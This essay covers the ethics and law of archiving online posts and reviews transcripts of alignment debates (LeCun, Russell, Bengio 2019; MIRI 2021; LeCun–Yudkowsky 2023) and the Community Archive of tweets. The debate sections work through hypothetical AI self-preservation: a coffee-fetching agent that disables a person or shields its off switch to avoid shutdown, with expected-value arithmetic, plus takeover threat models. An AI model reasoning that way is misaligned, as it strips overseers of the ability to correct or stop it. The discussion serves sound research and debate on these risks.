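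A reasonable compromise is to give more weight to an author's decision to delete a post when the author is a private person and the post had little influence. When a prominent researcher deletes a forecast that others relied on, it is easier to justify quoting it briefly and noting the deletion. In either case, the person who copied the post can keep the full text privately while asking the author why they removed it.

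### Copyright, data protection and platform terms

Whoever writes a post normally owns the copyright in its wording. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so anyone may explain an argument in their own words.

Reproducing a whole thread requires permission or a legal exception, such as fair use under section 107 of the US Copyright Act. To decide whether a use is fair, courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. For a scholarly copy of an old thread, the purpose and market effect favor fair use, but copying every word counts against it.

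Article 10 of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, permits fair quotation from works that are already lawfully available to the public. A public tweet meets that condition, but a message in a private Slack channel probably does not.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, even if they made it public themselves. Article 6 requires a publisher to have a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's interests do not override. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, with exceptions for freedom of expression and for public-interest archiving or research that erasure would seriously impair.

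Article 85 of the GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with free expression, including academic and journalistic work, so the exceptions vary by country. The case for an exception is much stronger for an essay quoting a researcher's public argument than for a searchable copy of an entire server.

Platform rules can be stricter than copyright law. X and Facebook prohibit automated collection without permission, and someone who ignores this may lose their account or face a lawsuit. X also requires API users, including commercial archives, to delete their copies of removed tweets. According to CivicPlus' *User Privacy Restrictions On X (Twitter) Content FAQs*, this rule also covers tweets made private, but not tweets by CivicPlus' clients or direct messages those clients sent or received.

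### A decision procedure

Before publishing a copy, an editor can work through these steps:

1. Establish who could read the message when its author wrote it.
2. Check whether those people can still read it. If the author removed it, ask why.
3. Check whether the source of the copy limits its use, for example through API terms, server rules or a confidentiality agreement.
4. Decide whether a summary or a short quotation would be enough.
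5. Show each person the exact text that would appear under their name, and ask for permission.
6. Remove private details and remarks about people who took no part.
7. Publish the copy with its provenance and a way to request corrections.

Suppose a well-known researcher's public Twitter thread about instrumental convergence is still online. An editor can quote the central claim and link to the thread without asking. Before reposting the whole thread, the editor should ask the researcher and anyone whose reply is important to the argument. If a minor participant doesn't answer, the editor can summarise their objection without naming them. If the researcher has deleted the thread and objects to a repost, the editor should publish no more than the short quotation needed to discuss the claim.

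If someone using a pseudonym makes the best objection in an open Discord server, the editor needs that person's permission to quote it. Anyone can join the server, but the writer was probably addressing the people in the channel. The editor should also follow the server's rules, but a moderator's approval doesn't replace the writer's. If the editor can't find the writer, the editor should paraphrase the objection and credit an unnamed member, because a member could use an exact quotation to find the account.

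Finally, if the message is in an invitation-only Slack workspace run by an AI laboratory, the editor should by default publish nothing, not even a paraphrase, since the idea itself may be confidential. Being able to export the channel does not give an administrator the right to publish it. The editor would need agreement from everyone quoted and from the laboratory. It is often easier to ask the author to write a new public version of the argument, which the laboratory can check for confidential details. This default may not apply to a message that reveals serious danger or wrongdoing, but anyone considering disclosing one should first get legal advice about whistleblowing.

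## Publishing a debate as a transcript

Three debates about alignment are on the open web as transcripts that name the speakers and change little of their wording. In 2019 Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, copied a Facebook discussion among well-known AI researchers. In 2021 MIRI invited researchers to argue on Discord and published the logs. In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had earlier criticized Facebook, transcribed a Twitter argument between LeCun and Yudkowsky.

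| | Facebook, 2019 | Discord, 2021 | Twitter, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main participants | LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, Rossi | Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Soares | LeCun, Yudkowsky |
| Editor | Pace, who took no part | MIRI, the host | Mowshowitz, a critic of LeCun |
| Permission | Offer to make edits after publication | Agreed in advance | No sign that he asked |
| Changes | Typos and layout | Typos, a few sentences, some reordering | Commentary and later tweets added |
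| Readers' main complaint | The two sides talked past each other | Long and hard to follow | Unfair to LeCun |
| Later use | Dozens of posts link to it | Summaries and a public question session | Evidence of LeCun's views |

### The 2019 debate on instrumental convergence

In late September 2019, LeCun posted a link on Facebook to "Don't Fear the Terminator", an opinion piece he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador for *Scientific American*. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover by confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate. Evolution gave some animals that drive, but AI did not evolve.

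A commenter, Elliot Olds, replied that the people most worried about AI were making a different argument, known as instrumental convergence. In Olds's example, an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because it could not make money while off, and would seek power, because power would help it make more. Olds had never seen LeCun answer this argument.

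Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, then put the argument in mathematical form. Pace copied the discussion that followed to the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019).

#### The coffee example

Russell described a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent chooses actions, chance affects the results, and some results earn a reward. In his example, the agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person may switch it off before it does so, but the agent can press a button that disables the person. Russell said the best policy is to press the button, even though nobody has given the agent hatred, ambition or a wish to survive.

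He gave no numbers, but it is easy to supply some. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off first is p = 0.01. The expected rewards are:

leave the person alone: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

disable the person: 1

The agent gains 0.01 by disabling the person. A smaller chance of shutdown makes the gain smaller, but the gain is zero only if the chance is zero.

If the designer subtracts a penalty, c, for disabling anyone, pressing the button is worth 1 − c, so any penalty above 0.01 makes the agent leave the person alone. In general, the penalty has to be larger than p times the value of the coffee. A cautious designer could set it at 1,000 without working out the exact figures.

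This is what LeCun had in mind when he said that simple terms in the objective would prevent such behaviour, and in the toy example he is right. Russell's worry is about actions the designer did not think to penalise. Zador provided one by accident when he suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. With a penalty of 0.02 for disabling the person, the choices look like this:

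| Action | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disable the person | 1 | 0.98 |
| Shield the off switch | 1 | 1 |

The penalty protects the person, but the agent now does best by making itself impossible to switch off. Russell told Zador that this was one of the things he was trying to avoid. The designer can add a second penalty for shielding the switch, but there may be a third way to avoid shutdown.

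LeCun would expect to find such gaps in the objective and fix them one at a time, as societies do when they change the law. That works as long as people can still change the objective after they notice the problem. An agent that has protected its off switch may also have prevented people from correcting its objective. LeCun and Russell therefore agreed about more of the example than their tone suggests, but they disagreed about whether designers would get the chance to correct a misstated objective.

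Zador also objected that attacking people is risky, because they may retaliate or build robots to defend themselves. If an attack gets the agent destroyed with probability q, disabling the person is worth only 1 − q, and the agent should attack only when q is less than p. Russell replied sarcastically that Zador had changed the problem. Zador had changed it, but whether a claim holds for real machines depends on which version is closer to the real world, and the coffee example can't show which one is.

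Russell's own remedy was to stop building machines that treat their objective as fixed and fully known. In the thread he said that a machine uncertain about what people want should avoid disturbing parts of the world whose value is unclear. The same uncertainty can give a machine a reason to leave its off switch working. Suppose the agent believes the person will intervene only when fetching the coffee would do harm, and that this harm would be worth −5. Disabling the person is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−5) = 0.94, less than the 0.99 for leaving the person alone. The agent accepts shutdown without any penalty, but only because it believes the person knows something it does not.

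#### How the positions changed

Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell, and LeCun gave five reasons not to worry:

1. The robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee.
2. Only very stupid designers would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when unexpected problems appeared.
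4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and energy needs would make it vulnerable to attack.
5. A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world, where people clever enough to build such machines gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared this concern to worrying about cars without brakes.

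Francesca Rossi, who worked on AI ethics at IBM, also asked why anyone would build a machine that was not aligned with human values. She thought alignment was a difficult research problem and had to be part of any picture of future AI, but she was more optimistic than Russell. She hoped that combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning, in which programs work with explicit rules and concepts, would help. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute replied that there were too many exceptions to write into an objective one by one, and that companies would be under pressure to sell AI before it was safe.

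Russell replied to Rossi that people were building misaligned machines all the time. One of his examples was software that chose social media posts to maximise clicks. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, responded that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He offered this as an example of people correcting an objective. Russell said it proved his point, because a company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective in the first place.

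Each of them was partly right, since Facebook did make the mistake and, by LeCun's account, also corrected it. The example doesn't show whether people would have time to correct a more powerful system. Bengio raised this problem in the last comment that Pace copied, writing that as organisations and machines become more powerful, they can more easily exploit gaps in their objectives and do more damage, which leaves little time or warning.

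By then LeCun had narrowed the disagreement. He suggested that both sides could agree that nobody can predict every effect of a set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. The remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective nobody could modify. LeCun had earlier said that such threats have to be designed on purpose. Russell had answered with climate change, which nobody designed and which he blamed on corporations pursuing a fixed objective, profit.

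Bengio did most to keep the discussion going. Halfway through, he summarised both sides in six steps and guessed that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving alignment, while Russell would not. None of the three had given a probability. Bengio also warned that one foolish or greedy person could release a dangerous AI even if everyone else knew how to build a safe one, a danger the others had hardly discussed.

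### Comparing two copies of the thread

Pace said he was reproducing the conversation "for posterity" and had improved the formatting and fixed some typos. He offered to make edits if anyone he had quoted asked. Readers can check his transcript against Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, which contains most of the same comments and briefly introduces the participants.

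The two copies have almost identical wording, and the small differences suggest that the second editor went back to Facebook. Pace's copy has "tis goal" in Olds's text and "Zadorr" in Bengio's, while the other copy has both words right. The other copy has "uncertainy" in Bengio's text, which Pace corrected. Both copies have Russell misquoting Rossi's question as "Why would be build machines", so that error is almost certainly Russell's own.

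The larger differences are in what each editor left out:

| Part of the thread | Pace's copy | Parlons Futur |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's answers to Chris Rose and Emilio Frangella | Missing | Included |
| Comments by Rossi, Mallah and Yuri Barzov | Included | Missing |
| The two comment threads | Separate | Run together |
| Several comments in a row by one person | Separate | Often merged |
| Time of each comment | Missing | Missing |

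The Parlons Futur version leaves out Rossi, which changes the meaning of a later comment. Russell's answer to her question appears directly after a comment by LeCun, so a reader would assume that Russell was quoting LeCun. The editor said they had left people out for clarity, but the page doesn't mark where Rossi's question was cut.

Two of LeCun's five reasons look like throwaway remarks in Pace's copy because it omits the answers that explain them. Rose asked what advantage superintelligence would give anyone in a fistfight. LeCun replied that heat limits how much computing power fits into a given space, and that energy and the speed of light limit communication, so a smarter machine would have to be bigger and use more power, which would make it easier to attack. Frangella objected that nobody can predict the behaviour of something far more intelligent than humanity. LeCun answered that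 a virus can't predict a person's behaviour either, but can still kill them. That is a reasonable reply to Frangella, since a defence doesn't always require understanding the opponent. It gives less support to LeCun's claim that a defensive AI would almost certainly win, because most viruses don't kill the people they infect.

Neither copy shows which comment each reply answered, so readers sometimes have to guess. Russell tells LeCun that "this seems to be a very weak argument" without saying which argument he means, then adds that people don't need to know how a future system will work to see that it could be dangerous. He was probably answering LeCun's remark that, without a design for such a system, they were arguing about "the sex of angels", but six other comments come between the two in Pace's copy.

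Anyone quoting the debate should therefore use both copies. Even together they are incomplete, since Parlons Futur mentions that many other people took part.

### What readers did with the 2019 copy

LeCun shared the LessWrong page on Facebook, which suggests that he did not object to it. A new discussion began under his post, including an exchange between Zador and Robby Bensinger, the MIRI writer who had edited Yudkowsky's posts in 2013. LessWrong links to this discussion but does not reproduce it. After Pace had copied the original Facebook thread, another reader of the transcript added a comment there linking to their own paper on failures that arise when several AI systems interact.

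One LessWrong reader thanked Pace because they would never have found the discussion on Facebook, which they considered a terrible place for public debate. Another was glad to have the information but thought the participants often talked past each other. The site's moderators added the post to their list of recommended reading, partly to encourage people to archive discussions from elsewhere.

By January 2023, about 40 other posts and comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum had linked to Pace's copy, counting an essay twice if it appeared on both sites. They include an annual review of alignment research and a proposal for a public collaboration between people who disagree about AI risk. *Fetch The Coffee!*, an October 2019 post, responds specifically to Russell's example. People rarely cite a Facebook comment this often, and the copy's stable address probably helped as much as the text.

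Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave the most useful response, which restated LeCun's five reasons as research topics. For example, he compared giving an AI a task that ends to work on AI with limited goals, and adding new terms to its objective to work on corrigibility. Byrnes thought all five ideas were reasonable but much harder than LeCun assumed. Another commenter complained that Byrnes had translated LeCun into the language of alignment research, and that a machine that fights bad machines was very different from existing proposals for AI-assisted oversight.

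Byrnes's summary was easier to use than the original. A later reader who wanted to explain LeCun's 2022 plan for human-level AI linked to the debate, admitted to not having finished it, and pointed to the summary. That reader used the transcript mainly as evidence for the summary.

#### Turner's review

LessWrong holds an annual review in which readers nominate and vote on posts that are more than a year old, and it has published some of the winners in books. Bensinger nominated Pace's post in the 2019 review. He didn't think the discussion worked well on its own and suggested adding some of the comments or an analysis. He thought it would interest both people in alignment who wanted to understand why the field disagreed about safety and newcomers who wanted to know what the field's leaders thought.

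Alexander Turner, a doctoral student who had spent the summer of 2019 trying to prove that instrumental convergence exists, agreed about the first group but not the second. He considered the debate historically important but found it confused and not very illuminating. He saw little sign that anyone had changed their mind, and would not have used the debate to introduce anyone to the subject.

His technical criticism was that nobody in the thread had asked a precise question. He thought they should have specified a model of the environment and the objectives they thought an agent might have. Then they could have debated how likely it was that seeking power would be the best policy, or that an AI would learn to seek power in training.

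Suppose that switching an agent off always leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one its objective ranks highest, avoiding shutdown is best for three objectives out of four. The coffee example covers only one objective, so it can show that self-preservation is possible without a survival instinct, but not that most objectives lead to self-preservation. Turner published a formal treatment in December 2019, a little over two months after the debate.

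Turner also singled out LeCun's claim that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones. LeCun had asked how else to explain why animals such as orangutans live mostly alone and do not dominate one another. Turner thought the claim went too far, but after a reader defended it, he conceded that a related argument was good. If some intelligent animals seek power and others do not, designers might be able to build AI that does not. Another reader replied that male orangutans sometimes fight to the death.

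Turner later warned readers that his review treated a reward function as if it specified what an AI wants, a mistake he now considered damaging. He had come to think that rewards shape an AI's behaviour during training but don't necessarily become its goal. The coffee example also assumes an agent that maximises its reward, which a trained system may not do.

Turner did the rest of his analysis in a Google document, where he checked the debate claim by claim. It was the most detailed criticism of the Facebook argument, but no known copy survives. He probably stored it in a university account that he lost in 2022. In 2024 he added a note to his review that ends "Archive, archive, archive." The argument itself survives in at least two copies.

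Turner was right about newcomers, who would have to work out for themselves that LeCun and Russell were often answering different questions. But the transcript is useful to a reader who wants to know what LeCun believed in 2019, even if the argument is not a good one. Someone who replied to Turner agreed that the conversation was not especially insightful but valued having a public record of it.

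Permission came up again during the review. A commenter, evidently Pace, doubted that the debate would be chosen for the book but promised that if it was, he would try to find the participants and ask for legal permission. He had not thought this necessary for the web copy.

### The 2021 MIRI conversations

MIRI planned its debates for publication, so it could record them much more carefully. Between 5 September and 27 November 2021, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares discussed the future of AI with researchers from other groups. Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano were the main opponents, and Ajeya Cotra, Carl Shulman, Jaan Tallinn and Rohin Shah also took part.

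MIRI calls the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw" and introduced them as a complete record of several Discord channels it had set up for the purpose. The editors fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, and added paragraph breaks, links and figures. The only substantive content they removed was the names of people who did not want to be cited. They moved some messages to make the conversation easier to follow and marked the places with extra timestamps.

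Each block of messages begins with the speaker's surname and the time to the minute. The participants had also written summaries in Google Docs and commented on them, and MIRI inserted these at the relevant points in the conversation. A colour key separates the main speakers' chat from other people's messages, emails, document comments and later additions. Readers can therefore distinguish what someone typed during the argument from what they added later, which they can't do with either copy of the Facebook thread.

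The series contains twelve chat logs and some related essays. MIRI published every log on its own blog, LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, and nine of the twelve also have audio versions. If one site disappears, the text will survive on the others, though readers' comments are spread among them. An index page gives the dates and a short summary of each log. After the last log, MIRI held an open discussion on LessWrong in which Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Soares and Shah invited questions.

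#### What they argued about

The first log is about how hard it is to align an AI powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky thought every plan for stopping others this way needed a system that searches possible futures and picks actions that lead to the one it is aiming for, and that such a system is dangerous by default. Soares compared the plan to a laser that must hit a small, distant target through fog and around mirrors, so it needs ways to correct for anything that scatters or redirects the beam. People who try to shut the AI down or change its goal also disturb the beam, but the designers want the AI not to correct for them. Yudkowsky and Soares thought it was very unnatural for a system to correct for other disturbances but not for these.

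Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky's abstract idea of a goal-seeking system could predict much about real AI. He expected AI with narrower abilities to do many kinds of scientific research better than people. He was also optimistic about training AI on limited tasks with human feedback.

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI progress. Christiano argued that the technology for human-level AI essentially already existed, and that people would steadily scale it up over the coming decades, with gradual and fairly predictable effects. Yudkowsky replied that nobody yet knew how to build such an AI. He expected that when someone found out, the AI would take people by surprise and soon become able to save or destroy the world.

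These logs also contain details that a summary would probably leave out. In one, Yudkowsky and Ngo discuss what Yudkowsky got wrong in his debate with Hanson about foom. Yudkowsky says that he made a correct argument about a different subject, and that Hanson's view failed for more ordinary reasons than he had expected. This is relevant to anyone studying the AlphaGo exchanges, but it appears in the middle of a conversation on another topic.

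#### Complaints about length and order

MIRI gives no total word count for the logs, but the participants took twelve weeks to write them, and the sections are numbered continuously from the first log to section 19 in the last. Scott Alexander titled his January 2022 account of the Ngo debate "Practically-A-Book Review".

In notes on Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader called the second log "frustrating to read" because it jumped between topics and spent too much time on how people ought to reason. The reader also found it hard to tell what Ngo was getting at, because he asked many questions without stating his own opinion. The reader thought Soares had moderated well but wished he had been stricter about keeping the discussion on topic.

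A later log opens with a document in which Ngo explains why he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky. The same reader expected a clear case but found loosely connected points, and reread the document several times to work out the argument. The notes on Issawiki reconstruct it roughly as follows. General AI is difficult to build, which gives people time. Meanwhile, narrower systems will improve and sometimes go wrong in ways that alarm governments. The United States and China will then stop everyone else from developing dangerous AI, which Ngo thought would take about as much competence as banning chemical and biological weapons.

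The reader was still not sure that this was what Ngo meant. One person did a good deal of work to extract a paragraph, and everyone else who reads only the log has to repeat that work. The notes are also unfinished. They list three of the logs, and one entry has only a title.

Yudkowsky had the opposite worry, that other people's summaries would misrepresent him. On 6 November he added a prominent note to one of the logs after some attempts to summarise it had gone wrong. He asked people not to write that his "main idea" or "key point" was such-and-such. He explained that everyone he argued with found different things obvious, so he chose his arguments to suit the person. With Ngo, he stressed the points Ngo doubted, which were not necessarily the ones he considered most important.

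Earlier the same morning, Shah had emailed draft summaries for his newsletter to Ngo and Yudkowsky and asked whether he was misrepresenting them. These may have been the attempts that prompted the note. Shah revised his summary before publishing it, and the last log begins with the discussion of his drafts, so readers can compare the published summary with the conversation and see what the participants objected to.

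### The 2023 Twitter argument

In April 2023, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued with Yudkowsky on Twitter about whether smarter-than-human AI threatened humanity. Mowshowitz had not seen anyone else preserve the exchange, so he formatted it as a transcript and added a response. The transcript became more useful about two months later, when Twitter closed threads to people without accounts.

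LeCun thought it irresponsible to frighten people about AI. He compared powerful AI systems to corporations, which can do things no individual can and which societies control through laws. He had offered Russell the same comparison in 2019. Yudkowsky rejected it, arguing that people don't combine their intelligence very well. He doubted that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant in every way than the mathematician John von Neumann.

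Yudkowsky's example was a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a large group of people led by four grandmasters. One reader objected that chess allows only one move at a time, while a company can have thousands of people working at once. Mowshowitz noted that the East India Company had acquired armies and ruled much of the world's population, so corporations had not always stayed under control.

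The chess comparison is good evidence that a group can lose to one excellent mind at a single hard problem, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that people can divide up. The example of the East India Company is a stronger objection to LeCun, since he was relying on society's record of controlling corporations.

The argument also became personal. LeCun accused Yudkowsky of scaring teenagers, and Yudkowsky replied that LeCun worked for a company that had contributed to many cases of teenage depression. A faithful transcript has to include both remarks, even though neither has much to do with whether AI is dangerous.

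#### Commentary in the same post

Mowshowitz called LeCun's position obvious nonsense and accused him of arguing in bad faith. Many of the comments that followed were about whether LeCun was a troll, whether his salary had influenced him and whether he could speak freely as an employee. Other commenters defended him, pointing out that he had won a Turing Award and had a rough plan for building AI safely.

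One commenter pointed out that a tweet Mowshowitz had linked to did not state or imply that AI posed "zero threat". LeCun seemed to think the danger was low for now and that people could reconsider if things got worse. Mowshowitz changed the line, though the post still presents LeCun as believing that corporate law will reduce the risk to zero. The commenter also said the argument had confused believing there is no threat with believing people will see a threat coming and stop. The second belief leads to a more useful debate about how much warning there will be and whether a company such as Meta would stop.

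Bengio had reached almost the same question at the end of the 2019 thread, but the 2023 argument did not start from there. In a tweet that Mowshowitz later added to his post, LeCun repeated that until somebody had a credible design, they were discussing the sex of angels. He said the worst that could happen was that people would fail to make such systems safe and would not deploy them. In 2019 he had accepted that people might disagree about the risk of building a dangerous system by accident, a possibility the later statement leaves out. It is hard to know whether he had become more confident or was being brief on Twitter, but readers can compare the two statements only because someone copied both.

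Mowshowitz also added material to the post after publication and announced the additions in the comments. They were an exchange between LeCun and Elon Musk, LeCun's response to the physicist Max Tegmark, and Yudkowsky's answer to that response. A reader noticed that one of LeCun's tweets appeared twice. The post misspells LeCun's name in places, and the title of the other copy of the 2019 debate misspells Russell's, so a search for a transcript may need to include likely misspellings.

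The transcript and the response would have been better as separate posts. People who disagreed with Mowshowitz could then have cited the exchange without also sending readers to his response, and LeCun would have had less reason to distrust the transcript.

### When a transcript is enough

A transcript is enough for someone who wants to know what a person said or whether they later changed their position. It may also be enough for a short debate with a good moderator. The copied part of the 2019 thread takes perhaps twenty minutes to read, and Bengio's summary in the middle helps readers keep track of the debate.

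Readers who want to know whether an argument is sound will usually need a distillation, which keeps the reasoning and drops the conversation. Nobody in the 2019 thread worked out when a penalty would stop the coffee robot, or how a second way to avoid shutdown would affect the result. A few lines of arithmetic show that LeCun's safeguard works against a known danger and that Russell was worried about unknown ones. Readers of the transcript have to work this out themselves from a thread that also covers orangutans, the gun lobby and climate change.

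A distillation is also necessary when a debate is too long for most readers to finish, or when a participant never states their whole case in one place. Both were true of Ngo's side of the MIRI conversations. Without a careful account, readers will depend on whichever summary they happen to find.

A distillation can misrepresent the debate it summarizes. Byrnes may have made LeCun's ideas sound closer to alignment research than they were. Mowshowitz attributed a stronger claim to LeCun than the linked tweet supported. The finished essay on naturalized induction omitted an objection. Writers can reduce these risks by linking each claim to its source message, saying which steps are their own reconstruction, and including the best unanswered objection. It is also worth showing a draft to both sides, as Shah does, though the writer doesn't have to accept every correction, because participants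 may want to improve an argument they lost.

If there is time for only a transcript or a distillation, the transcript should take priority. It preserves wording that no one can recover from a distillation, and if it is good, someone can write a distillation from it years later. Turner's lost document shows that the analysis needs a second copy too.

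## Building searchable collections of many posts

People make transcripts of debates they already consider worth saving, but a searchable collection can also preserve arguments that nobody has noticed yet. Collections that contain alignment posts range from a database of millions of tweets to a handful of quotations on a programmer's blog.

### What a collector has to decide

A collector can copy every post or select the best ones. Copying everything takes little judgement and saves replies that look dull but later turn out to be important, but readers have to search through jokes and small talk. A selection can be read straight away, but it contains only what its compiler noticed and liked.

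Organising a collection by author is easier than organising it by topic, because a platform's export already contains one author's posts. A topic collection is more useful to people looking for old arguments, since it can put both sides next to each other, but someone has to decide which posts belong. The collector can also store summaries instead of the posts, but these can mislead in the same ways as a distillation of one debate, and nobody is likely to check every summary in a large collection.

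Some collectors store only the addresses of posts. Ecosyste.ms' *tweet-archive* describes a program that builds a web page from a list of tweet ID numbers. The page fetches the tweets from Twitter each time someone opens it, so deleted and protected tweets no longer appear. This deliberate choice respects an author's decision to delete a tweet, but it preserves nothing that Twitter has stopped showing. A collector who stores the text keeps the argument, but must decide what to do when an author wants it removed.

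Whoever hosts a collection can change it or shut it down. Shehata, a founder of the Community Archive, wanted groups to be able to run their own copies so that nobody had to trust a single organisation with the data. He suggested that some groups might keep an invitation-only collection and publish only statistics or an anonymised part of it. They could open the rest later. This approach would suit a research group that wants to keep its Slack history but isn't ready to publish it.

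Text is cheap to store. At a few hundred characters each, 12 million tweets fit on a memory stick. Building and running a collection mainly takes people's time, to write the software, answer contributors and fix mistakes.

### The Community Archive

The Community Archive began in December 2023, when Omar Shehata tweeted a suggestion that people pool their Twitter exports. Shehata, writing as DefenderOfBasic, says in *How the Twitter Community Archive started* that he made a prototype in July 2024 where anyone could upload and search their own tweets. Francisco Carvalho, who writes as xiqo or xiq, saw it and built the full version, which he announced on 5 September 2024. The founders then approached the owners of well-known and long-standing accounts one by one and helped them request and upload their data exports.

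The upload page reads the export on the contributor's computer and sends the archive their profile, tweets, likes and lists of followers and followed accounts. It leaves out direct messages, email addresses and deleted tweets. Contributors can now withhold their likes or limit the upload to certain dates. For each tweet, the database records the text, the time, the number of likes and reposts, and the ID of the tweet it replies to. At launch, xiqo said that storing images would cost too much, so arguments made in diagrams or screenshots of text may be missing.

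Anyone can query the database through its API, and the code is public. Contributors agree to release their data under the MIT License, a software licence that allows almost any reuse, including commercial use. *The Community Archive* (Duderstadt, Vendrov and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the archive's privacy policy in full. The policy warns contributors that people may use the data to train language models or to draw conclusions about their psychology. Contributors can delete their upload from the site at any time, but they can't recall copies that others have downloaded, and those copies make the archive hard to lose.

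#### Growth

Shehata counted about 1 million tweets in the archive's early days. By early 2025 it had 5.5 million from 246 accounts. *Exoskeletons for online communities* (Variengien and xiq, 17 November 2025) gives a total of 7 million, and *Epistemic Garden Index* (xiq) gives the newest figures, 12 million tweets from 334 contributors by August 2026.

The founders also advertised 16 million tweets from about 250 accounts in their Manifund funding appeal, *Building tooling to map how ideas spread*. That count probably included tweets that contributors had only liked.

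Between early 2025 and August 2026, the number of contributors to the Community Archive rose by about a third, while the number of tweets more than doubled. If the 88 new accounts had supplied all the new tweets, they would have averaged about 74,000 each, over three times the earlier average. Existing contributors probably added many of the new tweets, either by uploading again or through the browser extension that the archive announced in September 2025.

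The extension's store page implies that it collects every tweet its user sees, but xiq says that it streams tweets only from people who have agreed to this. If so, it skips a reply from an opponent who hasn't agreed, even when the reply is on the user's screen. The extension then keeps contributors' tweets up to date, but their conversations can still be missing replies.

#### Who pays

The appeal on Manifund, a site where people fund projects, was for $100,000. Of this, $60,000 was for Carvalho's living expenses for a year, $20,000 for a part-time developer, $10,000 for computing, travel and other running costs, and $10,000 for administration. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, promised to match up to $50,000 in donations.

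Small donors could not have paid for this, since the Community Archive's fundraising page lists 36 contributors, total income of about €6,000 and spending of €214. The page also credits Beth Barnes, who leads METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, with funding Carvalho. More recently, Carvalho's organisation, Epistemic Garden, has named Buterin, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Peter Wang as supporters.

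#### Which alignment arguments it contains

The site's list of contributors is the first place to look for a particular alignment researcher. The copy that Duderstadt and colleagues prepared for other researchers can't be used to look someone up, because it replaces account names with invented ones and scrambles the ID numbers. But it keeps the full text, so searching X for a distinctive sentence will probably identify its author.

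Duderstadt and colleagues used software to sort 5.4 million tweets into 598 topics, and artificial intelligence was among the five most common. But that topic is much wider than alignment. One of their sample posts, for example, is about an interesting session with ChatGPT.

They also listed 100 words that did not appear in the archive before 2018 but that many contributors used afterwards. The list includes "yud", a nickname for Yudkowsky, "gwern", "infohazards" and "rlhf", a method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. Contributors evidently write about Yudkowsky and Gwern, but this doesn't show that either man has uploaded anything.

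The list also gives reason to be cautious about the archive's early years, because it includes "carbs" and "hardship", which people were using long before 2018. Either the archive has few older tweets, or the filter was faulty, or both. At least 71% of the tweets in the researchers' copy date from between January 2020 and June 2024, so the archive is more likely to help with an argument about ChatGPT than with one about AlphaGo.

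### When only one side joins

A volunteer archive contains a complete exchange only if everyone in it has joined. If half of the people in a community upload their tweets, and who joins has nothing to do with who argues with whom, the chance of having both sides of a two-person exchange is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. This table gives the result for other rates:

| Share of people who join | Both sides | One side only | Neither side |
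|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 56% | 38% | 6% |

A smaller share of three-person exchanges would be complete. At a joining rate of 50%, the archive would have all three sides of only one in eight.

In practice, people join an archive because their friends do. Suppose 60% of a close-knit group upload their tweets, but only 5% of outsiders do. The archive then has both sides of 36% of the arguments between two members, but only 3% of those between a member and an outsider. Alignment researchers' sharpest critics are often outsiders, so a reader of such an archive may see mostly disagreements within the group.

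Duderstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers are unlikely to be typical of Twitter users. They compare the archive to the university karate club in a famous 1970s study of friendships, because both are small networks that researchers can observe completely. The comparison works for who follows whom among the contributors, but less well for arguments, because half of an argument can come from people who did not contribute.

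When a contributor replies to an outsider, the archive has the reply and the ID of the outsider's tweet, but usually not its text. Unless a contributor liked the missing tweet or it is still on X, the reader has to guess the objection from the reply. This is risky because people tend to answer the weakest version of an objection.

The most active fifth of accounts, about 49 people, posted 64% of the tweets in the archive, averaging roughly 70,000 each. The others averaged about 10,000. A search for opinions on a subject may return dozens of tweets by only two or three people, so counting the authors helps show whether a view was common.

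#### Tracing where a term came from

The archive's founders are mainly interested in how ideas spread. In *We're submitting a paper about the Community Archive to top ML conferences!*, Xiq gives the example of "solarpunk", a word for optimistic environmental fiction and design. A core group of accounts began using it about two years before the rest. Duderstadt and colleagues found that core accounts also tended to be earlier in using the words on their list of 100 new words.

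Someone could use the same method to look for the first person to write about "doomers" in AI. It would find only the first contributor to use the word, since whoever coined it may never have uploaded anything. The statistical test also compares posts rather than people, so a few heavy users in the core group could account for much of the result.

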